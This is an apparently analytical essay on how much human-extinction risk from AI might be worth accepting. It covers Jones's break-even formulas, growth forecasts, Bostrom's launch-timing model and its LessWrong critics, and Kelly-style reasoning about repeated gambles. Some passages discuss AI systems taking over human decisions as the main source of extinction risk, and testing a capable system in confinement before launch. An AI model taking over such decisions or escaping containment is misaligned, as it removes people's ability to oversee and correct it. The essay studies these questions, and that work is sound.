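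The economists Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7% a year would double the economy in 15 years. They bet that most people would name much lower growth rates if first asked how much richer they expect everyone to be by then. Their main explanation for unrealistic forecasts is that people may extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy.

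They accept the theory. An ordinary textbook model will produce explosive growth once machines can replace workers, because labour then stops being the bottleneck. But they doubt that all the other necessary conditions would hold together. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy. People would have to keep spending on the things machines make, though they might prefer to spend on land or on services provided by other people. Firms would have to find buyers and keep investing. Cyberattacks using AI would have to leave most of the value intact, and AI would have to automate research well enough for technology itself to take off. Moll and Imas have bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

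The largest recent survey of experts points to even slower growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts from economists, people who work in AI or AI policy, forecasters with strong track records, and the public. The survey closed at the end of February 2026 and included 69 economists, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run it. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in official and private forecasts. If AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, a rate the United States has reached before, after the Second World War.

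Karger and colleagues found that the disagreement among experts comes mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from economists underrating the technology. Further large advances in AI's abilities may therefore not settle the argument.

Other estimates vary even more. Karger and colleagues report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.5 to 1.3. According to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, the two papers use the same formula and differ only in their inputs. At the high end, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly take over human work.

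We can't yet decide between them from the data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve found that AI had only a small effect on productivity growth across the economy. They thought the recent improvement probably had causes older than generative AI. Slow growth today is weak evidence about the 2030s, since most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

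*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the substantial scenario, which matches the median American adult's expectations about AI, it makes GDP 8% larger by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's mental work.

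The extreme scenario also shows why average growth can mislead. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts GDP in that scenario at $44.4 trillion in January 2030, about a third more than the $33.6 trillion expected without AI. But workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so workers as a group would receive about $20 trillion either way. Until governments or owners shared the gain, all of it would go to people who own capital, and people who live on wages would bear the risk without benefiting.

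The next table applies Jones's one-time-risk formula to these growth rates, with a year of life still worth six years of consumption and 2% growth without AI. It assumes that each person's consumption grows as fast as GDP.

| Growth with AI | Where the figure comes from | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median forecast, Karger and colleagues | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
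| 3.5% | Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 9.7% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 4.5% | Middle of Moll and Imas's range | 15% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 10% | Jones's assumption | 36% | 10% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 15% | Extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues | 48% | 12% | 5.6% | 2.1% |

At the growth rates most economists expect, and with γ between 1.5 and 2, the break-even extinction probability is about 1 to 6%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% exceeds every entry at γ = 2 or 3, though at γ = 1.5 it might fall just below break-even if growth reached 15%. LeCun, who isn't worried about extinction at all, could go ahead in any of these cases. Aaronson's limit of 2%, which he chose with gains in knowledge in mind, happens to be close to the break-even probability for an economist who expects rapid AI progress and has a γ of 2.

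The table simplifies by assuming that the higher growth begins immediately and never stops. A slow start would lower the numbers, and an acceleration after 2050 would raise them.

A deeper problem is that growth and extinction risk probably aren't independent. Growiec and Prettner argue that explosive growth is impossible while people still make the important decisions, because human judgement would be the slowest part of every process. On their account, growth of 20 to 30% a year would require AI systems to take over those decisions, and most of the extinction risk comes from that takeover. If they are right, the growth rate in the bottom row can't come with the low extinction risk that fits the top row. With 3.5% growth, AI might remain a tool and pose little danger. The fair comparison is between slow growth at low risk and fast growth at high risk, and if utility has a ceiling, the extra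 growth adds little to the acceptable risk.

### Danger that comes later or grows with the economy

Growiec and Prettner revisit Jones's question in *The Economics of p(doom)*, but they allow the danger to arrive after AI has taken over. Their preferred case has γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, compared with 1.75% without AI. If the danger comes all at once at the start, their planner accepts an extinction probability of up to 0.28%. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept 45%.

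They agree with Jones on the most important point, that the answer depends on whether γ is above 1. They also agree that when γ is above 1, the speed of growth hardly matters. At γ = 1.5, raising AI-driven growth from 10% to 40% a year increases their break-even probability only from 0.18% to 0.30%.

With the same γ of 1.5 and slower growth, Jones's formula gave an acceptable extinction risk of about 10%. Most of the difference comes from how each paper values a life. Jones chose his utility function to match the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at the minimum consumption needed for survival, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million for an average American, whereas US policymakers value a whole life at about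 $10 million.

If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and the rest of the calculation stays the same, the break-even probability rises from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% therefore mostly reflects an extraordinarily high value of life, though some people quote it as the result of ordinary risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, the calculation makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, much closer to Jones's six, and the two papers then give similar answers.

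Their results on timing, which are harder to find elsewhere, assume that extinction is certain but comes only after a number of years of very fast growth. A planner with γ = 1.5 would accept this only if humanity had at least 196 years left, while a planner with logarithmic utility would accept it with 42. The second planner would knowingly give up everything after those 42 years in exchange for wealth during them, largely because a discount rate of 3% makes welfare 42 years away count for little more than a quarter as much as welfare today.

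A lower discount rate has opposite effects in the two cases. When extinction comes at a known later date, a more patient planner requires that date to be further away. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner requires 267 years. When the danger is immediate and survivors then enjoy endless growth, lowering the discount rate raises the extinction probability the same planner would accept from 45% to 88%. A lower discount rate raises the value of the future that extinction would destroy, but when utility has no upper bound, it raises the value of a much richer future even more.

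The argument for growth is weakest if the danger rises with output. Growth might bring new weapons, or pollutants whose effects appear too late, and an AI that keeps its original goals might do nothing about them. Growiec and Prettner assume that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard rate. At 30% growth, consumption doubles every two or three years, so the hazard rate climbs steadily and extinction is eventually certain.

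For γ = 1.5 or 2, they conclude that the planner should never choose AI on these terms, which is slightly too strong. Without any link between output and danger, AI brings only gains, so the planner would still choose it if the link were weak enough. They calculated that the acceptable link was too close to zero to measure, but with Jones's lower value of life the planner would accept a somewhat stronger one. They also tried a milder version in which the hazard rate rises with consumption but levels off. At γ = 1.5, the planner accepts AI only if the hazard rate levels off below about 0.009% a year, or 1 in 11,000. With logarithmic utility, the limit is about 1.7% a year.

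Investors can usually accept more risk for a higher expected return. But if extinction risk rises with output, faster growth makes people richer sooner and also brings forward the years when the annual risk is high. If utility also has a ceiling, most of the benefit comes from the first few doublings of output, while every later doubling adds as much danger as the first.

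## When the gain is longer life

People who are already rich gain little from more money, but they would gain a great deal from another fifty healthy years. Jones therefore reran his one-time-risk model, assuming that an AI able to raise growth to 10% a year would also cure enough disease to halve the ordinary death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%. In the model, this doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The break-even extinction probability rises from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3, so a 10% risk becomes acceptable at either value.

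### Trading years for years

Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", so a year of life gained offsets a year of life lost, however rich people are. If someone's yearly risk of dying from disease or accident falls by half a percentage point while the yearly risk of extinction rises by half a point, they are as likely to be alive in thirty years as before.

A short calculation shows where most of the 29% comes from. Ignore growth, and suppose that every year of life is equally good. Halving the death rate lowers Jones's effective discount rate, which includes ordinary deaths, from 2% to 1.5%. An unending stream of good years is then worth 66.7 such years instead of 50, so

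break-even probability = 1 − 50/66.7 = 25%.

The calculation doesn't involve γ, which is why the results for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are so close. Growth adds only the last few points.

In the same model with γ = 2, cutting the death rate by even a tenth adds about 11 years to a 100-year life expectancy. That would justify an extinction risk of 5.2% even if AI added nothing to growth. Raising growth from 2% to 10% forever would justify slightly less, 4.9%. If the death rate halved, but only after 20 years, the break-even extinction risk would still be about 23%.

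Caring more about the future can make the acceptable risk even larger. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born every year, nobody discounts the future, and everyone lives 200 years instead of 100, so the break-even probability is 50%. He also tried a very low discount rate with infinite consumption. At γ = 2, the break-even probability was 3% without the medical gains and 91% with them. Slightly different inputs would change the 91% a lot, because it depends on the effective discount rate falling from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable.

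Jones uses the halving of the death rate as an illustration and offers no evidence that AI would achieve it. But his result means that someone who thinks AI will transform medicine can accept a sharply curved utility function and still favour a large gamble.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) goes much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, although he spent much of his career arguing that preventing human extinction should be a global priority. He has not changed his mind about the danger, but he objects that critics who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette treat not building it as safe, when about 170,000 people die every day. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

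He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient may live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The operation could kill them at once, but if it works they get many more years in better health. A sensible patient might accept a high risk of dying in the operation, and might also wait a while if a better surgeon would soon be available.

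Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout, counting only the interests of people alive today. He leaves future generations to a separate analysis, which he says he may never write.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. With an extinction probability *x*, launching raises life expectancy as long as

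(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Much smaller gains would still support a large risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk debate. In the comments, he said he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He meant only that building superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. He had seen opponents of AI claim or hint that it would lower life expectancy even at much smaller risks, and on his assumptions they are wrong.

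### How long to wait

The choice is rarely now or never, so Bostrom next lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. In his model, a year's delay gives the average person a 2.5% chance (1 in 40) of dying before the new medicine arrives. In exchange, the extinction probability falls. The best moment to launch is when it has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is today's death rate of 2.5% a year, m₁ is the later rate of 0.07%, and r is the speed of safety progress. If researchers cut the risk by a tenth each year, r is about 10.5% and the launch point is about 19%. People facing a 20% risk would wait eight months, people facing 50% would wait nine years, and people facing 10% would launch at once.

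If safety work halves the risk every year, the launch point falls to about 3%, and the wait is never more than five years because progress is so fast. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the launch point is 69%, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one at a time, to make the model more realistic. The break-even column below applies his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching. The other columns give his figures for the best waiting time when safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year.

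| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also discount later years at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also make life after AI twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| Also let extra years count for less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

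Discounting makes by far the biggest difference. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33, because nearly all of those years are far in the future. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year.

A better quality of life after AI has the opposite effect, up to a point. Once that life is good enough, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the best date, because people then care mainly about surviving to see it.

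Bostrom applies curvature to length of life instead of consumption, so extra years count for less. He uses a mild value of 0.26, taken from health economics, which implies that someone would accept a 40% chance of dying today to double the (discounted) life ahead of them. Bostrom thinks few people would take that bet at 50%, and it's hard to believe many would at 40%. A stronger dislike of gambling with one's life would lower the acceptable risk.

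The waiting times also look too short by Bostrom's own figures. His 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the people alive, but his model has 2.5% of them dying each year. Its average of 40 years left is about right, but most people will die in old age, and a constant death rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years. With a death rate of 0.8%, the launch point in the basic model falls from 19% to about 6%, and people facing a 20% risk would wait about ten years instead of eight months. The correction is smaller if life after AI is also much better, since every year of waiting then delays that improvement for everyone.

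### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause before using it widely.

The reason for pausing late is that researchers could learn much faster with the actual system, which they could test in confinement and use to help with their own work. In one of his examples, they cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year, after which progress slows to 5% and eventually 2%. If the risk is 20% when the system first exists, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to about 10%. If the risk starts at 5%, the best pause is under four months.

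If developers could also choose when the system arrives, they should often hurry. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan in the model is to get it immediately, then pause for 1.3 years. AI would have become somewhat safer during the five years of building, but more slowly than during the pause, and people would have died in the meantime.

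The advice depends on these assumed rates of progress. It also requires developers to stop when they would lose the most by stopping. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead over rivals, but he estimates current leads at a few months, shorter than many of the pauses his model recommends. A longer pause would need governments or an international agreement, and he lists many ways that could go wrong. For example, work might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

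He also considers using safety tests to decide whether to launch. With such tests, people do better by committing to a rule than to a fixed launch date. The rule is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it fails.

### What people want besides a longer life

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that the paper's calculation describes what people want. He expects that an average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would find the question crazy and wouldn't accept even 1%. He also thinks that such a gamble would need the consent of a solid majority of humanity, a requirement the paper never mentions.

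Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way out, because he can answer anyone who calls his conclusion reckless by saying that it only follows from one moral view, which he may not hold. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states his assumption near the start of the paper, and near the end he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also says without qualification that surgery is the right analogy, and that sentence is much easier to quote than the caveats.

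On LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection about preferences. People want their children to be happy, they want the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want to hurry for their parents' sake. These wishes may roughly cancel out among people already alive. Bostrom's answer doesn't cover people who hope for grandchildren they don't have yet, because those grandchildren aren't alive to need a cure.

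Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, argued this point most forcefully. He said that if everyone became infertile but lived out their days happily, almost any politician would call it a catastrophe, yet a model that counts only the welfare of living people would show no loss. He added that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future, and that he wanted to study one part of a more complicated morality on its own. Both can be right about how people behave, since people can care less about the future than the present and still care about it.

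Another commenter changed the basic model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% initial risk and safety improving by a tenth a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 years, so they could easily bear the sacrifice. Regardless of what we owe future people in theory, a modest preference among people alive today for humanity to continue is enough to remove most of the reason to hurry.

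The same commenter also asked readers to imagine killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same as in the 97% gamble, but hardly anyone would agree to the killing, even though, unlike a lost gamble, it would leave survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Those are good reasons to reject the killing, and also reasons to think that average life expectancy leaves out a lot of what matters, as Bostrom accepts.

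### Old and young

A heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, but launching superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people in perfect health. Bostrom agrees that the best launch date differs between people. Those who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose and less time to wait.

The extinction risk worth accepting can differ greatly between an 80-year-old who would live exactly ten more years without AI and a ten-year-old who would live exactly seventy more. If both discount the future at 3% a year and AI would raise their life expectancy to 1,400 years, the 80-year-old should accept an extinction probability of up to about 73%, and the child only about 10%. Without discounting, the limits are 99% and 95%, so the conflict nearly disappears, but only because both then care so much about the distant centuries.

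Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since they tend to have shorter lives ahead of them. One could instead hold that everyone deserves about seventy years and that further years matter much less, which would favour the young and a later launch. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk a child's life to extend their own.

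The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which a commenter on LessWrong questioned. If only one person in ten got it, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years. The break-even probability based on that average would be 77%, even though nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years.

### Whether the medicine needs superintelligence

Several commenters on LessWrong thought Bostrom had left out the most obvious alternative, getting the medicine some other way. Ordinary research might slow ageing within a few decades, and narrower AI systems, built for biology and unable to act on their own, might speed up that research. One commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely these alternatives are to work.

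Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, because most people alive today would live to benefit. He also models a case in which the death rate falls to its post-AI level as soon as a capable system exists, before anyone launches it. With a 50% initial risk and a 3% discount rate, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause is about 15 years.

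In the comments he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to slow down, but said it has been slow so far. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might help, and saw this as another reason to pause late. He doubts that medical advances would reduce deaths quickly, because trials take years and treatments take longer still to reach most of the world. That is a reasonable objection to relying on narrow AI, but it also applies to superintelligence. In his basic model, death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds, so the model may overstate the harm from a few years of delay.

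Another commenter suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after they die in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Anyone willing to accept a 97% risk of extinction for a chance at a very long life should find cryonics attractive, because nobody else dies if it fails. Bostrom thought there was a decent chance that current methods already preserve people well enough to be revived, but noted that hardly anyone signs up. Perhaps most people doubt that it works, or want a very long life less than the models assume.

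Jones's 29% break-even probability depends on the same question. In his model, AI accounts for the entire fall in the death rate. If safer methods could deliver half of that fall, the break-even probability for the dangerous system at γ = 2 would drop to about 18%. If they could deliver all of it, the dangerous system's only added benefit would be growth, and the break-even probability would be 4.3%.

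## A loss with no recovery

The third premise of the argument treats extinction as a bad return that good enough odds can outweigh. Investors have good reason to think of crashes this way, because they usually still own something afterwards and can invest again, and over a few decades the good years tend to make up for the bad ones. Extinction would leave nobody to recover the loss, so the comparison with investors fails. It is less clear whether this rules out taking the gamble. That depends largely on whether humanity would take it once or many times.

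### What makes a loss irreversible

An irreversible loss allows no recovery, further bet or correction. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, discussed such losses in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. He points out that economists have long studied depressions, wars and pandemics, and that people eventually rebuild after all of them. Extinction leaves "no later generation to repair the damage".

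He expresses the difference in a standard formula for the welfare of a whole society:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(cₜ) × Sₜ dt.

The integral adds up the utility of consumption, u(c), over all future years, and e^(−ρt) lowers the weight of later years at the discount rate ρ. E is the average over all possible outcomes. The survival term S equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. Consumption falls in a recession or a war and later recovers, but after an extinction S stays at 0, so later years add nothing to the total.

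Suppose a disaster removes a third of everyone's utility for ten years, after which they recover completely. At a discount rate of 2%, that is as bad as losing about three good years today. Extinction is as bad as losing 50 good years, or 17 times as bad as the disaster. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the loss from the disaster is still only a little over three years, but the loss from extinction rises to 1,000.

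Leigh concludes that extinction differs from other disasters in structure as well as scale. His formula only partly supports this, because the loss is still a finite number of good years, which a planner can multiply by a probability like any other loss. Jones's models already do this by setting utility to zero forever after extinction. The break-even probabilities in earlier sections therefore already include the permanence of the loss, and lowering them again for that reason would count it twice.

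The formula leaves out what people learn from a loss. A lender who underestimates the chance of default learns this from the losses and charges more next time. After extinction, nobody could correct a mistaken estimate of the risk, which is one reason waiting can be worthwhile.

### Disasters that kill people

Some ordinary disasters are not fully reversible either. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) models disasters that permanently lower consumption, though growth then continues from the lower level. It measures how bad each one is by the share of consumption that people would give up forever to prevent it.

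Their main result is that society can't judge such disasters one at a time. In one example with γ = 2, two disasters would each halve consumption at some future date. If only one threatens, people would give up 33% of their consumption to prevent it. If both threaten, preventing either one is worth 40%, because another loss hurts people more when they will already be poorer. Preventing both is worth 60%, less than the 80% you get by adding the two values, because paying to prevent one leaves people with less to spend on the other.

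Extinction reverses the effect of a second threat, because humanity can die out only once. At a discount rate of 2%, removing a 1% annual risk of extinction raises the value of the future from 33 good years to 50 if there is no other danger. If another 1% risk remains, the value rises only from 25 to 33. So someone who thinks humanity is likely to die out soon anyway has less reason to worry about AI, which helps the case for accepting some risk.

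Martin and Pindyck deal mainly with lost consumption in their 2015 paper and add deaths in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020). They assume the value of a statistical life is seven times a person's lifetime consumption. At γ = 2, an event that kills a random 10% of people is then more than six times as bad as a 10% fall in everyone's consumption. The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 killed about 5% of people in Europe and the United States and had little effect on what the survivors consumed. By this measure, it was as bad as a 26% fall in consumption. Preventing pandemics that come once in 50 years on average and typically kill 4% of people would be worth about 10% of consumption.

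Another problem with inferring society's tolerance for danger from share returns is that Barro's explanation of the equity premium counts the output that countries lost in wars and depressions, but not the deaths. Martin and Pindyck note that the deaths in those wars probably did more harm than the lost consumption. Even if the premium is fair payment for the lost output, it reveals little about what people would want in return for the deaths.

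However, their method can't simply be extended to extinction. At γ = 2, it treats each death as equivalent to a fall in that person's consumption to an eighth of its normal level. It would therefore count everyone dying as no worse than everyone surviving on an eighth of what Americans consume today, which is more than Americans consumed in 1870. Martin and Pindyck designed the measure for disasters in which each person's risk of dying is small, and they warn that it becomes unreliable when very many people die. Valuing every American life this way gives about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of everything the country will produce in the next 40 years. Their model also allows for survivors to inherit what the dead leave behind, which couldn't happen after an extinction.

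### Why investors can rely on averages

In the earlier example, a lender needed about one extra percentage point of yield to make up for a 1% chance of default. Suppose the lender makes one such loan a year for 69 years, using a small part of their savings each time. The chance of at least one default is about 50% (1 − 0.99^69). A default would cost the lender only that year's loan, and on average the extra interest from the other loans covers it. The more loans the lender makes, the closer the actual return is likely to be to the average.

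If humanity accepts a 1% risk of extinction 69 times, its chance of surviving them all is also about 50%. After 230 times, the chance is about 10%. Repetition makes the lender's result more predictable, but it makes humanity's extinction more likely, and extinction would end the series and destroy everything gained from the earlier risks.

### The Kelly rule

John Kelly derived the Kelly criterion for favourable bets that a gambler can repeat in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). He considered a bet that doubles the stake with probability *q* and otherwise loses it. A gambler who stakes everything each time has the highest expected wealth, but will certainly go broke if the game continues indefinitely.

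Suppose the gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction *f* of their money each time. After *W* wins and *L* losses, their starting money has been multiplied by

(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Over many bets, the share of wins settles down to *q*. The money therefore grows fastest at the value of *f* that maximises

q × log(1 + f) + (1 − q) × log(1 − f),

which is f = 2q − 1.

If the gambler wins 99% of the time, the best stake is 98%. A loss leaves them with 2% of their money, but six wins in a row would put them ahead again. Holding back that 2% only slightly slows the growth of expected wealth, from a factor of 1.98 each round to 1.96. A gambler who stakes everything has only an even chance of still having any money after 69 rounds. Under the rule, the gambler never stakes everything unless winning is certain, because at f = 1 the second term contains the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity.

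Kelly's theory requires that gamblers can reinvest their winnings and choose the size of their stake. Humanity can't stake 98% of its existence and keep 2% in reserve, so the theory can't be used to choose the size of an extinction gamble. It does give a reason not to stake everything repeatedly, but that reason is weaker for a single bet. Kelly acknowledged that if the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued being broke compared with having a fortune. According to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025), the economist Paul Samuelson later made a similar argument, that no single strategy can be best for every utility function.

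### Doubling the Earth

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen put an extreme version of such a bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried had just said that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth would appear somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything would disappear, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

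In the transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Bankman-Fried never quite said yes. He first assumed that the two Earths could not interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway, and he asked how anyone could know the odds. But he then accepted "the pure hypothetical" and defended playing repeatedly. When Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, he replied that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

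Two years later, Judge Lewis Kaplan, who sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud, described him as willing to "flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen (2024) set the remark beside the original exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. The judge left out the second Earth and the caveats, but a coin flip is a fair approximation of the 51% odds.

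Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, because there is a 51% chance of having twice as much. Ten rounds raise it by 22%. But the chance of surviving all ten is 0.51^10, or 0.12%, so the whole expected gain comes from a 1-in-840 chance of having 1,024 Earths.

Bankman-Fried's caveat about settling the second Earth matters because even a risk-neutral player would refuse the first round if the new Earth added less than 96% of the value of the old one. A gambler following the Kelly criterion, offered the same odds on money, would stake only 2% of their bankroll.

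His reply to Cowen is correct for any fixed number of rounds. But a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, because one more round always raises the average payoff. Someone who follows that reasoning keeps playing until they have lost everything. This is a serious problem for risk neutrality. It doesn't refute Jones, whose planners value each doubling of consumption less than a risk-neutral player would.

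### How logarithmic utility can allow extinction risk

An investor with logarithmic utility follows the Kelly rule and refuses even a tiny chance of losing everything. Jones's planner also has logarithmic utility but accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction. They choose differently because they assign different utilities to the worst outcome.

The investor's utility is the logarithm of wealth, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of having nothing therefore makes expected utility minus infinity, and no gain can make up for that. Jones's planner has a utility of 6 + log c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1, and gives death a utility of zero. Extinction then lowers utility by 6 units. This is as bad as consumption falling to one four-hundredth of today's level, but a large enough gain can outweigh it.

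Adding 6 to the utility of every outcome in which people are alive can change a choice between gambles only when some of the outcomes involve death. Ordinary investments don't carry that risk, so even a complete record of someone's investments would not show how much extinction risk they would accept.

Real people don't act as if death had a utility of minus infinity. If they did, they would spend everything they had to avoid the slightest danger and would never cross a road for pleasure. The value of a statistical life would be infinite rather than about $10 million. Setting the utility of death to zero doesn't always work either. Martin and Pindyck point out that when γ is above 1, the usual formula gives negative utility at every level of consumption, so death would seem to be an improvement. Like Jones, they use the value of a statistical life to work out how bad death is.

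Jones's formula still gives a strange result when consumption is zero. If people stayed alive with no consumption, their utility would be minus infinity, so the planner would prefer certain extinction to even the smallest chance of that outcome. Logarithmic utility is unreliable near zero, and the investor's refusal to take any risk of losing everything depends entirely on how the function behaves there. The Kelly rule therefore doesn't prove that a rational person must reject every risk of extinction.

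### One gamble or many

People regularly accept small risks of death for money or convenience, even though death is irreversible for them. Someone whose choices match a $10 million value of a statistical life would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for $10. If an irreversible loss were never worth risking, nobody should drive to a restaurant. So the permanence of extinction, however much it raises the stakes, is not enough to show that a single gamble is wrong.

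Repeating the risk matters more for a species than for a person. Someone who accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk of death every year for 60 years has about a 0.6% chance of dying from it, and would eventually die of something else anyway. A species that accepted the same yearly risk of extinction for 10,000 years would have a 63% chance of dying out, and it might otherwise have lasted far longer.

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on LessWrong, uses this to argue that humanity should refuse such gambles now. Anyone persuaded by the benefits this time will probably be persuaded again, and a promise to stop later is easy to put off. The essay makes exceptions if AI would lower the total risk of extinction, or if the alternative is a fate worse than extinction.

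Whether this willingness leads to near-certain extinction depends on how planners value the gains. Suppose a planner can double consumption again and again, and each time accepts the highest extinction probability that leaves expected utility no lower. The chance of surviving each step is the utility before it divided by the utility after it. When we multiply these fractions together, everything in between cancels out:

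chance of surviving every step = utility at the start ÷ utility at the end.

The table applies this to ten doublings, using Jones's utility functions and, for comparison, a planner whose utility rises in proportion to consumption.

| Planner | Risk accepted for the first doubling | Risk accepted for the tenth | Chance of surviving all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility proportional to consumption | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
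| γ = 1 | 10% | 5% | 46% |
| γ = 2 | 7.7% | 0.014% | 86% |
| γ = 3 | 5.9% | 0.00002% | 92% |

At γ = 2, the total risk a planner will accept can never exceed one in seven, however many doublings are available, because today's utility is already six-sevenths of the ceiling. This planner can accept a gamble today and still refuse nearly all later ones, so the essay is wrong about this case. Its argument does hold for a planner with logarithmic utility, who always finds another doubling worth some risk, and those risks add up to eventual extinction. Anyone who uses logarithmic utility to defend one large gamble therefore needs some other reason to stop afterwards.

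A ceiling on the value of consumption doesn't limit how much extinction risk longer lives could justify. In one of Jones's examples, where nobody discounts the future, doubling everyone's lifespan justified a 50% risk. Taking two such gambles in a row would leave a 25% chance of survival.

A commenter on the essay questioned whether AI would involve repeated gambles, since for a company building it, success promises "robust safety with no future draws". If the first superintelligence turned out to be safe and could protect humanity from later dangers, the gamble might happen only once. But a company could survive its first dangerous system by luck, without knowing how to make the next one safe, and would then have to gamble again.

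## Waiting and paying for safety

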